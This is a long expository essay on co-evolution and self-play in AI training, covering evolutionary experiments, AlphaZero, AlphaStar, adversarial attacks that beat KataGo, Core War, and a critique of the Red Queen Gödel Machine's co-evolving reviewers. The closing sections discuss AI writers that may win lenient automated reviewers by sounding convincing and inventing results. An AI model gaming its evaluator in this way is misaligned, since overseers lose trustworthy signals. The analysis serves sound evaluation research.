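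A 2015 follow-up, *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, explains how Wiser and colleagues tested the usual expectation that organisms in a constant environment eventually run out of ways to improve. They fitted two curves to the data, a hyperbola and a power law. Each curve rises more slowly over time, but only the hyperbola approaches a ceiling. Both fitted well, but the power law fitted much better. When the researchers used only the first 20,000 generations to predict the rest, the hyperbola underestimated the later gains.

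Growth without a ceiling could meet the definition of open-ended growth and still be very slow. If fitness follows a power law in time with an exponent of 0.1, it rises by about 7% each time the elapsed time doubles. If one gain of 7% takes four years, the next takes eight and the one after that sixteen.

The experiment also shows that a fixed environment does not always saturate as a test can. A bacterium's "score" is how well it grows compared with its neighbors, which has no equivalent of 100%. Each flask holds hundreds of millions of cells, so selection can act on advantages far too small for a suite of 100 tests to detect. This suggests developers could sometimes get past a stall without co-evolution by using a fixed measure with a higher ceiling and less noise.

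Each bacterium's environment still changed as its competitors improved, so the experiment partly resembles self-play under fixed rules. Good and colleagues (2017) also found that most of the twelve populations had split into lineages that coexisted for long periods, which suggests that the bacteria had become an important part of one another's environment.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

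Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, applied the idea to the practical problem of designing sorting networks. A sorting network puts a list of numbers in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the numbers at two positions in the list if they are in the wrong order. Networks with fewer comparisons are better. For lists of 16 numbers, people had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

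Hillis first evolved sorting networks without parasites. He placed 65,536 of them on a grid and scored each one by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. The worse-scoring half died out, and the survivors bred with others nearby. After a few generations, almost all viable networks passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to separate better networks from worse ones. The population also tended to settle on a few decent designs and stay there. The best network he found this way used 65 comparisons.

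He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When a flawed design became common, the tests that exposed its flaw became common too, which helped other designs compete. The populations without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but those with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands. The best network used 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

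This is a clear success for co-evolution, but its size is unclear. Hillis described the runs with parasites as consistently better and faster, and each generation needed less testing, but he did not report how many runs of each kind he did or how much total computation each used. He also tried two simpler methods, changing the tests over time and varying them across the grid, but described only the co-evolving version in detail because it gave the most interesting results. As with the phage experiment, we lack a comparison with tests that change without responding to their opponents.

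The setup also helped the networks a good deal by starting them with 32 comparisons that most of the best human designs share. No network could have fewer than 60 comparisons, so the experiment could match the human record but not beat it.

In a later, more systematic comparison, Pagie and Mitchell evolved rules for a row of simple computing cells to determine whether the row began with more ones or more zeros. When the test cases co-evolved with the rules, 86 of 100 runs produced a high-quality strategy, compared with 2 of 100 without co-evolution. The test cases evolved to exploit low-quality strategies, which kept those strategies from taking over. But Pagie and Mitchell also found that this exploitation could make the good strategies less general, so that a strategy that had evolved against unusual test cases could do worse on ordinary ones.

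### How simulated co-evolution fails

The simplest failure is cycling, as in the earlier example of a population that moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each generation beats the one before it, but the fourth loses to the second and ties with the first. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every generation wins a third of its games, loses a third and ties a third. A researcher who compared only neighboring generations would see a victory every time and miss the lack of improvement.

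Ability can even fall while each generation beats the last. Watson and Pollack (2001) studied games in which each player is just a set of numbers, so researchers can see its true ability. In one version, each player has two skills, and the contest depends only on the skill in which the two players are closest:

| Champion | Skills | Total skill | How it beats the previous champion |
|---|---|---|---|
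| First | 4 and 5 | 9 | – |
| Second | 1 and 6 | 7 | Closest on the second skill, 6 against 5 |
| Third | 2 and 4 | 6 | Closest on the first skill, 2 against 1 |

The third champion is the weakest overall and would lose to the first. In *Application of Fitness Sharing to Focusing on Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Sato and Arita use a game of this kind to study overspecialization, which can happen when opponents fail to test each other's weaker skills.

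Rosin and Belew (1997) proposed keeping good players from earlier generations in a "hall of fame" and making new players compete against them. They tested this and other techniques on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. In the two-skill game, a hall of fame would still contain the first champion, so the third champion would no longer look like a clear improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, the hall would soon hold rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, and no choice would score better than the others, so the hall of fame would remove the false appearance of progress without producing any real progress.

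Their other techniques address the variety of opponents. One of them, competitive fitness sharing, gives more credit for beating an opponent that few others can beat. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the players that can beat it, so ten players would get a tenth of a point each and a single player would get the full point. This protects unusual players that might otherwise die out because their overall record is poor.

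A second kind of failure, disengagement, occurs when one side wins every contest. Suppose ten networks face a new generation of ten tests, and every network fails every test. All the networks score 0 and all the tests score 10, so selection can't favor any network or test over the others, even if one network came much closer to passing. Random mutations then accumulate, and both sides may lose abilities before the contests become close again.

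Disengagement is the same problem as the zero gradient that *DAPO* identified in language-model training. It also resembles what happened in the early phage experiments, where the bacteria became unbeatable. One remedy is to give tests more credit for defeating some of their opponents than for defeating all of them. Wei and colleagues' bug-planting system similarly penalizes bugs that the solver never repairs.

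Ficici and Pollack (1998) analyzed a less obvious failure, the mediocre stable state, in which both sides settle into a routine that neither can gain by leaving. For example, if all the chess programs in a population play for quick draws, each earns half a point per game. A program that tries a more ambitious opening will probably lose at first, so selection removes it before its descendants can learn to play the opening well. The programs remain evenly matched and their scores stay stable, but they don't get better at chess.

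These failures make an even contest hard to interpret. If an agent passes half of its evaluator's tests month after month, the two may be improving together, or they may be cycling or stuck.

### Measuring whether anything improved

Cliff and Miller (1995) ran into this problem when they evolved simulated pursuers and evaders. If the pursuers catch the evaders half the time in generation 100 and again in generation 500, researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether both sides have improved. To find out, Cliff and Miller saved the best individuals from every generation and had current ones compete against the other side's ancestors. They displayed the results as a grid, with one square for each pairing of generations.

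With steady improvement, such a grid shows later pursuers beating earlier evaders, and usually beating the oldest ones most easily. The rock-paper-scissors players would instead produce repeating stripes of wins, losses and ties. Lenski's frozen bacteria allow similar comparisons between generations, and developers could make them with saved versions of a language-model agent. The method can take a lot of computation, since matching every generation of pursuers with every earlier generation of evaders requires about 125,000 pairings for 500 generations.

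Beating all of one's ancestors' opponents is still not the same as being good in general. Miconi (2009) distinguishes three kinds of progress:

- *Local progress* means doing better against current opponents. The rock-paper-scissors players achieve this in every generation.
- *Historical progress* means doing better against past opponents as well. A hall of fame encourages this, and contests between generations measure it.
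- *Global progress* means doing better against all possible opponents, including ones that never appeared during evolution.

Miconi argues that researchers often mistake historical progress for global progress, which is like testing a model on its training data. The mistake is easiest to make with a hall of fame, because a player selected for beating past champions will do well against them. Opponents from a separate evolutionary run, or human-designed opponents, provide a fairer test.

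Even those opponents are only a sample of the possible ones. Sorting networks are a rare case in which researchers can check every possibility that matters. A network that correctly sorts all 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list of 16 numbers, so Hillis could establish whether a network worked however much its parasites had changed. Researchers have no such complete list for a chess player or a bug-fixing agent, so their evidence of global progress depends on how well they choose the opponents or tasks they hold back.

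## What self-play achieved in games

Self-play has had its clearest successes in two-player board games. The opponent improves along with the player, but fixed rules still determine who wins.

Self-play also avoids saturation, because a Go player facing its equal wins about half its games however strong both become. Since the aim in Go is to win, the judge measures exactly what the designers want.

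### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's early versions of AlphaGo studied human games before playing any of their own. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its training loop works as follows:

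1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the game's result, *v*.
2. Before each move, a search program explores many possible continuations, guided by the network. It returns improved move probabilities, **π**.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends. The rules then give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
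4. Training adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖². The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

The prediction *v* is a learned evaluator that improves along with the player. Training corrects it using the result of each game, which the rules determine. If the network predicts 0.6 and the player loses, the first term is 2.56, but if it predicts −0.8, the term is only 0.04.

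Like some co-evolving systems, AlphaGo Zero tested each new version before using it to generate training games. The new version had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier version. AlphaZero dropped this requirement and updated one network continuously.

Both programs improved quickly. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). After 40 days, it surpassed Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two. In 100-game matches after training, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo.

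AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips, so four hours of training took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. AlphaGo Zero had a different network design and search method from its predecessor, so the 100–0 result doesn't cleanly compare self-play with learning from people.

Silver and colleagues used the same method for each game but trained a separate network for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

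### Why StarCraft needed a league

In the video game StarCraft II, players build economies and armies at the same time, and their strategies can counter one another in a circle. Roughly, an early attack beats a player who invests everything in the economy, a strong defense beats the early attack, and the economic player outgrows the defender. A program that trains only against the latest version of itself can go around this circle without getting better.

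DeepMind's AlphaStar therefore trained in a league of varied opponents. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three groups of agents, all of which began by learning from human games:

- *Main agents* play against themselves and against frozen copies of every past player in the league.
- *Main exploiters* play only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
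- *League exploiters* play against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

An exploiter can be a poor all-round player and still help by winning with a trick, because the main agents must then learn to stop that trick. AlphaStar reached the top Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of active players, according to DeepMind (2019). A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave exploiters specific goals and found that they became much better at spotting weaknesses.

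*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) explains in general terms when such variety matters. It pictures a game's possible strategies as a spinning top. Height represents overall skill, and the width at each height represents how much strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow near the best and worst possible play and widest in between, where many styles counter one another.

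"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have an enormous number of strategies of intermediate skill that beat one another in cycles. If each player can communicate *n* bits through its moves while either can still win, one can construct about 2ⁿ strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them, including a single cycle that contains them all. Each strategy uses its opening moves to identify itself, reads its opponent's identity, and then wins or deliberately loses according to a prearranged table. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, however, so the proof doesn't show that training will run into such cycles.

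The experiments are more informative about training. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled agents of varying skill in nine real games, including Connect Four and a tiny version of Go, and found the spinning-top shape in all nine. They then simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among strategies, but populations above a critical size almost always reached the best ones.

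On this account, a program that starts out stronger needs fewer kinds of opponent. AlphaZero's search steered it away from weak strategies, which may be why it could train against only itself. AlphaStar had no such search and needed a league of opponents even after learning from human games.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

If cycles fade as skill rises, a program that beats human professionals should rarely lose to a poor player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained programs to attack a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

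Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attacker completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against KataGo with the new rule in place, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts that it has a better than 99% chance of winning, often until one move before the capture.

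Human amateurs can beat this attacker, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. The spinning-top account allows some exceptions, because its formal version ranks groups of strategies and not every individual strategy, but this exception is striking. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned the attacker's trick from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

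KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after further training against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

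| Defense | Attacker's win rate | Visits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| None | 72% | 10 million | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
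| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |

The nine-round defense is a form of co-evolution. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final KataGo beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, which is clear progress by the usual test of replaying old opponents.

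But a new attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the final KataGo's computation, also used a ring and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. The defense did make KataGo harder to exploit, since the same attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which suggests that a shortage of good opponents limited progress.

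KataGo is still strong in ordinary games, but its weakness shows that an agent can become superhuman against opponents like itself and still fail against unfamiliar ones. Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, where the opponent has the same blind spot and so never exploits it.

### Smooth gains from more compute

Jones (2021) found in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that self-play, despite its rapid progress, still follows the usual relationship between computation and performance. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

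Jones measured skill with Elo ratings, which predict match results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player with a lead of *d* points should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game on average, or 76% for a lead of 200. In the range between random and perfect play, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training computation rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in that amount. Doubling the computation therefore adds about 150 points, enough to win 70% of games against the less-trained player, which Jones rounds to two-thirds.

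Performance improved smoothly, though he had wondered whether it would jump when a network hit on a key insight. Results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones. The gains stopped at perfect play, and the computation needed to reach it rose sevenfold with each step up in board size.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game where players make lines of five on a board with rotating sections. If two players are trained with computation *C*₁ and *C*₂, the first player's expected score is 1/(1 + (*C*₂/*C*₁)^*α*). The exponent *α* was 0.55 in both games, so doubling one player's computation raises its expected score from 50% to only 59%. For Hex, the exponent was about 1.3.

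Predictable gains can still be rapid. At Jones's rate, a ten-hour run would end about 500 points above a one-hour run on the same chips, if each used the best network for its compute budget. Gaining another 500 points would require a hundred-hour run. Anyone who watched only the first day would see very fast progress, even though each further 500 points took ten times as much compute.

A deflationist can therefore accept AlphaZero's success and still expect ordinary scaling curves from co-evolution. But neither study compared self-play with training against fixed opponents, so neither shows how much of the improvement came from opponents that kept getting stronger. Neumann and Gros give one reason to prefer matches to fixed tests, which is that a network's error on positions labeled by a game-solving program poorly predicted how well it played.

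### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* applies this kind of competition to Core War, using a language model to write the competing programs, called warriors. The warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction at a time. The memory holds both code and data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's next instruction with one that makes the opponent crash.

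Core War strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Coding Horror's *Core War* describes replicators, which fill the memory with copies of themselves; bombers, which scatter fatal instructions; and scanners, which look for opponents before attacking.

Each round of *Digital Red Queen* evolves one new warrior to fight all the previous champions, or only the most recent few in some versions. The search repeatedly picks a saved warrior, has GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, modify it, and runs the result in simulated battles. It saves the best warrior of each type, where types are defined by how many parallel processes a warrior starts and how much memory it uses. Saving warriors by type keeps unusual designs available for later changes, and results got worse without it. The round's champion then joins the opponents and never changes again.

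In a battle with *N* warriors and *T* time steps, the survivors at each step share *N*/*T* points equally. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. Warriors therefore score more by staying alive and by eliminating rivals quickly. As in Go, fixed rules determine the score exactly.

The researchers first trained programs for a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of the human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one of the resulting programs, but the average program beat or tied only 27.9% of them. Most programs had specialized in beating the opponent they trained against.

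They then ran the full process 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of these warriors, whether they had trained against one recent champion or many. One champion beat 80.1% and tied another 4.4%, but the researchers chose it as an example of a strong warrior, so the difference between its result and 27.9% overstates the typical gain.

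Training against a longer history also reduced cycling. When new warriors faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the last one, there were 77% fewer sets of three champions in which each beat one of the others and lost to the third.

The champions from different runs also became more alike in behavior. Their results against each human warrior varied less between runs as the rounds went on, though this trend was weak and visible only in data combined from many runs. Their code remained just as varied. Within each run, behavior also changed more slowly over time, partly because each new champion made up a smaller share of the opposition.

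Results against human-written opponents are better evidence of general improvement than victories over earlier champions would be. But later warriors were the product of more search, because each round began with all the previous champions as starting material. To isolate the effect of changing opponents, the researchers would need to use the same total computation with a fixed but varied set of opponents. The language model's weights never changed, so the experiment improved the warriors and not the model that wrote them.

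In a follow-up, *DEI*, several different language models share their best warriors after each round. *DEI* reports that this produces more robust warriors than self-play with one model. In *Import AI 440*, Clark (2026) expects this kind of competitive pressure to improve AI systems more broadly, alongside the work of human developers. That seems plausible for tasks, such as some in cybersecurity, where the outcome is as clear as a crash in Core War.

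### Tasks with no exact judge

When KataGo misjudged rings, its network predicted a win with high confidence, but the game was still a loss under the rules, so the developers could see the error and train on the correct results. If the network's prediction had been the only measure of success, an agent trained on it could have learned to build rings that would be captured and still received nearly the maximum reward. A language model that grades essays or research papers is closer to this second situation, because there is no final result to correct its grades.

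Developers can still use varied opponents, as the league did, and an archive of past champions, as *Digital Red Queen* did. They can also train new attackers after the main run, as Tseng and colleagues did, to look for weaknesses the archive misses. The steady supply of correct answers is harder to replace. Every finished game of Go adds another exact result, so more computation brings more reliable information about which moves work. A ground-truth anchor like the one Iacob and colleagues use grows only when people add labels.

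## The Red Queen Gödel Machine against a fixed evaluator

Iacob and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine to improve evaluators even for work that has no final result to check them against, unlike a game of Go. They compared it with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. In the third version of their paper (October 2026), they report that co-evolution did better in all five domains they tried. However, most of the differences are small relative to the noise, and there is good reason to doubt that better reviewing caused the gain in the main coding experiment.

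### Its predecessors

The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely available for real software, so later systems make a change and then measure whether it helped.

The Darwin Gödel Machine searches through agent code, using benchmark scores to decide which agents to modify next. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the machine's archive lets the search follow several lines of development at once.

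The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses parents by counting the successes of an agent and its descendants, because an agent's own score turned out to be a poor guide to how good its descendants would be. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one agent it discovered solved 57.0% of SWE-Lite, a set of software repair tasks, when running on GPT-5. That matched the best hand-built agents.

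HyperAgents extended the approach beyond coding. Each entry in its archive contains a task agent, which performs the task, and a meta-agent, which edits the code of both agents. The fixed-evaluator baseline in most of Iacob and colleagues' experiments combines this design with the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents.

### How the search works

Each entry in the Red Queen archive is a workspace, a folder of code containing one or more task agents, one or more evaluators and a meta-agent. For coding, the task agent is a coder and the evaluator is a code reviewer. The search repeats these steps:

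1. *Decide whether to add an agent.* The archive may grow only as the search gathers evidence. Its size is limited to roughly the 0.6 power of the number of evaluations, so 1,000 evaluations allow about 63 agents.
2. *Choose a parent.* The search favors agents whose families have succeeded most often.
3. *Edit the parent.* The meta-agent reads results from a few training tasks, along with the notes of earlier meta-agents, and edits a copy of the workspace. If the copy still runs, it joins the archive.
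4. *Score an agent on a task.* The result is a pass or a fail. The tasks come from a validation set that the meta-agent never sees. If the task needs a judge, the current evaluator decides, and this evaluator stays frozen until the next checkpoint.
5. *Compare evaluators at a checkpoint.* The search compares the current evaluator with challengers from the archive on the ground-truth anchor. The best one takes the seat, and the current evaluator wins ties.
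6. *Erase old scores.* If the evaluator has changed, the search deletes every score that depended on the old one.

An epoch is the period between two checkpoints. None of these steps uses the third set of tasks, the held-out test set.

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 30 of 40, while agent B passes 8 of 10 and its descendants pass 20 of 40. B's own score is higher, but A's family has passed 72% of its tasks and B's only 56%, so the search is more likely to edit A. The search draws a random success rate for each family from the range that fits its results, then picks the agent whose family has the highest draw, so agents whose families have few results still get picked occasionally.

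The search has to erase old scores when it replaces the evaluator because a pass from a lenient reviewer isn't equivalent to a pass from a strict one. It keeps the agents and their finished work, and the new evaluator regrades that work if the search returns to it. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores as an experiment, replacing the evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents (the rank correlation was at least 0.90), so the new evaluator had little influence.

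Regrading takes a lot of compute, so checkpoints become rarer as the search goes on, coming after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Over 1,000 evaluations, the ten checkpoints could require regrading at most 1,023 scores in total. Allowing a replacement after every evaluation could require regrading about 500,000.

### Choosing on cautious estimates

An evaluator that got 8 of 10 anchor examples right might be good or merely lucky. The search therefore compares candidates by what Iacob and colleagues call best-belief, a cautious estimate of the true success rate. For an agent or evaluator with *S* successes and *F* failures, it is

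BB_ε = the ε-quantile of Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*).

The Beta distribution here describes how plausible each success rate is given the evidence, assuming every rate was equally plausible beforehand. The experiments use ε = 0.05, so under this model there is a 95% probability that the true rate is higher than the best-belief.

A candidate with 8 successes in 10 has a best-belief of about 0.53, while one with 80 in 100 has about 0.725 despite the same raw success rate. A candidate with 70 successes in 100 scores about 0.62, so it would rank above the one with 8 in 10.

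This protects the search against lucky challengers, but it also means that a replacement isn't always a better judge. An evaluator can replace the current one because the search has tested it more. In their main coding experiment, Iacob and colleagues report that the first replacement reviewer kept the original's basic design and owed its higher score to more evidence.

### The results in outline

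The table gives the main results on held-out work. The percentages for papers and the grades for proofs come from panels of automated judges.

| Domain | Measure | Co-evolved | Fixed evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software tasks) | Solved, out of 28 | 82.1% (23) | 75.0% (21) |
| Polyglot (coding exercises) | Solved, out of 166 | 71.7% (119) | 69.9% (116) |
| Paper writing | Accepted by four reviewers, 100 papers | 40.5% | 21.8% |
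| Proof writing | Mean grade out of 7, 20 problems | 4.33 | 3.73 |
| Robot rewards | Mean score on jumping, 30 trials | 0.365 | 0.306 |

Apart from the robot experiment, each row compares one co-evolving search with one fixed search. These searches involve a lot of chance, since one useful early edit can affect the rest of the search. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of a difference comes from the method rather than luck.

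This is common in the field. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 22% reported independent test results from two or more runs of the full process.

Chen and colleagues also calculate how much apparent progress selection alone can produce. Suppose a search tries 99 edits that make no difference, and accepts an edit whenever its noisy score beats the current best. It will accept about four on average, and the reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. The Red Queen system's cautious estimates reduce this inflation, and its held-out tasks keep the inflation out of the final scores. Neither shows whether another run would find an equally good agent.

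### DeepSWE

DeepSWE is a software benchmark whose designers rewrote the tasks so that models could not have memorized them. Iacob and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for both the meta-agent, at high reasoning effort, and the coder, at low effort. Both searches scored coders with the benchmark's tests. The co-evolving search also used a reviewer, anchored to a set of accepted and rejected patches, to grade every patch the coder wrote.

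At equal search cost, the two searches had found coders with similar best-belief scores. The fixed search then found nothing better for the rest of its run, while the co-evolving search kept improving. The optimistic case predicts this pattern.

A two-task gap is weak evidence for this, though. Even if the co-evolved coder solved every task the other coder did plus two more, both extra tasks would go its way a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to favor either coder. The evidence is even weaker if the coders solved somewhat different sets of tasks, which seems likely.

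The comparison with the unmodified model is also less impressive at higher reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Unmodified model | Fixed evaluator | Co-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The co-evolved harness adds 13.3 points at low effort but only 2.7 at high effort, which is less than one task out of 28. Much of what the search discovered therefore seems to substitute for longer reasoning, and a skeptic would point out that raising the effort setting would have produced most of the improvement. The harness could still save money if running it costs less than the extra reasoning.

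### Did the reviewer help the coder?

The search replaced the DeepSWE reviewer 11 times. Iacob and colleagues compared each reviewer's verdicts with the benchmark's test results to see whether the replacements judged the coder's work better.

For most of the search, the reviewers accepted almost all patches, whether or not they passed the tests. The first six reviewers to replace the original accepted 89% to 100% of passing patches and 82% to 100% of failing ones. Iacob and colleagues say these reviewers gave the search "almost no signal". Only the last reviewer could tell the two groups apart, accepting 35% of passing patches and 21% of failing ones.

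The winning coder appeared after only three of the 11 replacements. The reviewers used until then could hardly tell working code from broken code, so their judgments seem unlikely to have led the search to a better coder.

The last reviewer's results show that progress on the anchor can eventually carry over to new work. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted far fewer of the failing patches than its predecessors did (19% compared with 85%), but also fewer of the passing ones (47% compared with 89%). Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passing and failing patches, was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for its predecessors. Guessing would give 0.50.

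A better explanation for the coder's success may be that the meta-agent worked on both roles, and that improving the reviewer suggested better ways to write code. Of the 52 accepted edits that changed code, 83% changed either code that both roles shared or each role's own code. The first edit in the winning line made the reviewer read the repository before giving a verdict and also gave the coder a new workflow based on what the task required.

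That would be a benefit of putting an evaluator in the workspace, but it wouldn't require the evaluator's verdicts to guide the search. The fixed search had no reviewer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adding a reviewer from the effect of replacing that reviewer with better ones. A third search, with a reviewer that never changed, would have helped to separate them.

Research on a different system suggests that selection may contribute less than the edits do. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed task scores from the search. Their system writes several edits to the same parent, checks that each version runs, compares the code, and combines compatible ideas. On 60 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, it raised an agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley machine 88.3%.

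Evaluating every candidate therefore added less than 3 points to a gain of more than 25. Ren and colleagues still needed some checks, since performance collapsed when they stopped filtering out broken agents. If the model's own judgment about code produces most of the improvement, a better evaluator can add little, at least in short searches on coding tasks.

### Polyglot and robot rewards

On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, the two coders performed about equally well. The co-evolved coder solved three more of the 166 held-out tasks, a difference of 1.8 percentage points, but the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points.

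The more interesting claim is that the co-evolving search used between 1.35 and 1.72 times fewer tokens to find its best agents, counting both generation and evaluation. Iacob and colleagues attribute this partly to the reviewer, which can judge a patch in a single query, while testing a coder takes many steps of editing and running tools. However, the comparison counts only the tokens used until each search first reached its best agent, and a developer running the search wouldn't know to stop at that point.

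In the robot experiment, agents wrote reward functions, the formulas that rate a simulated four-legged robot's performance as it learns. The search scored the functions on walking, and the held-out task was jumping. The Red Queen version added an obstacle to the robot's path after the first epoch and made the obstacle larger over time, but kept the same judge throughout.

This was the only comparison with repeated searches, five for each method. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without it. If the methods were equally good and eight of the ten searches succeeded, all five with the obstacle would succeed by chance 22% of the time. The mean score was also 19% higher with the obstacle, and the searches used about 11% more tokens.

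The result gives some support to changing the tasks during a search, but it supports co-evolution in the strict sense only if the agent's progress affects when the obstacle grows.

### Writing papers for automated reviewers

Paper writing has no benchmark of its own, so it is closer to the kind of task co-evolution is meant for. Iacob and colleagues anchored the reviewer to past decisions on human papers and had four automated reviewers judge 100 papers from each writer. The reviewers were a prompt from Sakana AI's automated-research project, one from HyperAgents, one from the fixed search, and the Red Queen system's own.

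The last column of this table leaves out the system's own reviewer:

| Writer | Search tokens | Sakana | HyperAgents | Fixed search | Red Queen | Mean | Mean without Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed search | 42.5M | 1% | 12% | 64% | 10% | 21.8% | 25.7% |
| Red Queen, early | 44.6M | 2% | 43% | 81% | 29% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Red Queen, late | 221.8M | 5% | 40% | 86% | 31% | 40.5% | 43.7% |

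Without the system's own reviewer, its acceptance rate is still about 1.7 times the baseline's, down from 1.86 times. The advantage also appears when search costs are nearly equal. With 100 papers per writer, a gap this large is unlikely to come from chance in the choice of papers, so this is the clearest difference in the study.

But the fixed search may have lost because its evaluator was badly chosen. Its writer learned from the Sakana reviewer, which rejected 99% of the writer's papers in the final test. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything does little to separate better papers from worse ones. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this reviewer was too harsh and gave the writer a weak signal. A fairer test would freeze a reviewer of suitable strictness, such as the best one from the co-evolving search, and use it from the start.

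It is also unclear what acceptance means here. One reviewer accepted 5% of the late writer's papers and another accepted 86%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. No human experts read the papers. The writer began as a single call to a language model with no tools, so any experimental results in its papers were presumably invented unless the task supplied them. A writer that gets more papers accepted under these conditions may be getting better at sounding convincing.

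### The adversarial reviewer

Language-model reviewers tend to be too generous to text written by language models. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted 45% of held-out human papers but between 64% and 86% of AI-written ones. A writer trained against such a reviewer gets high scores without improving much.

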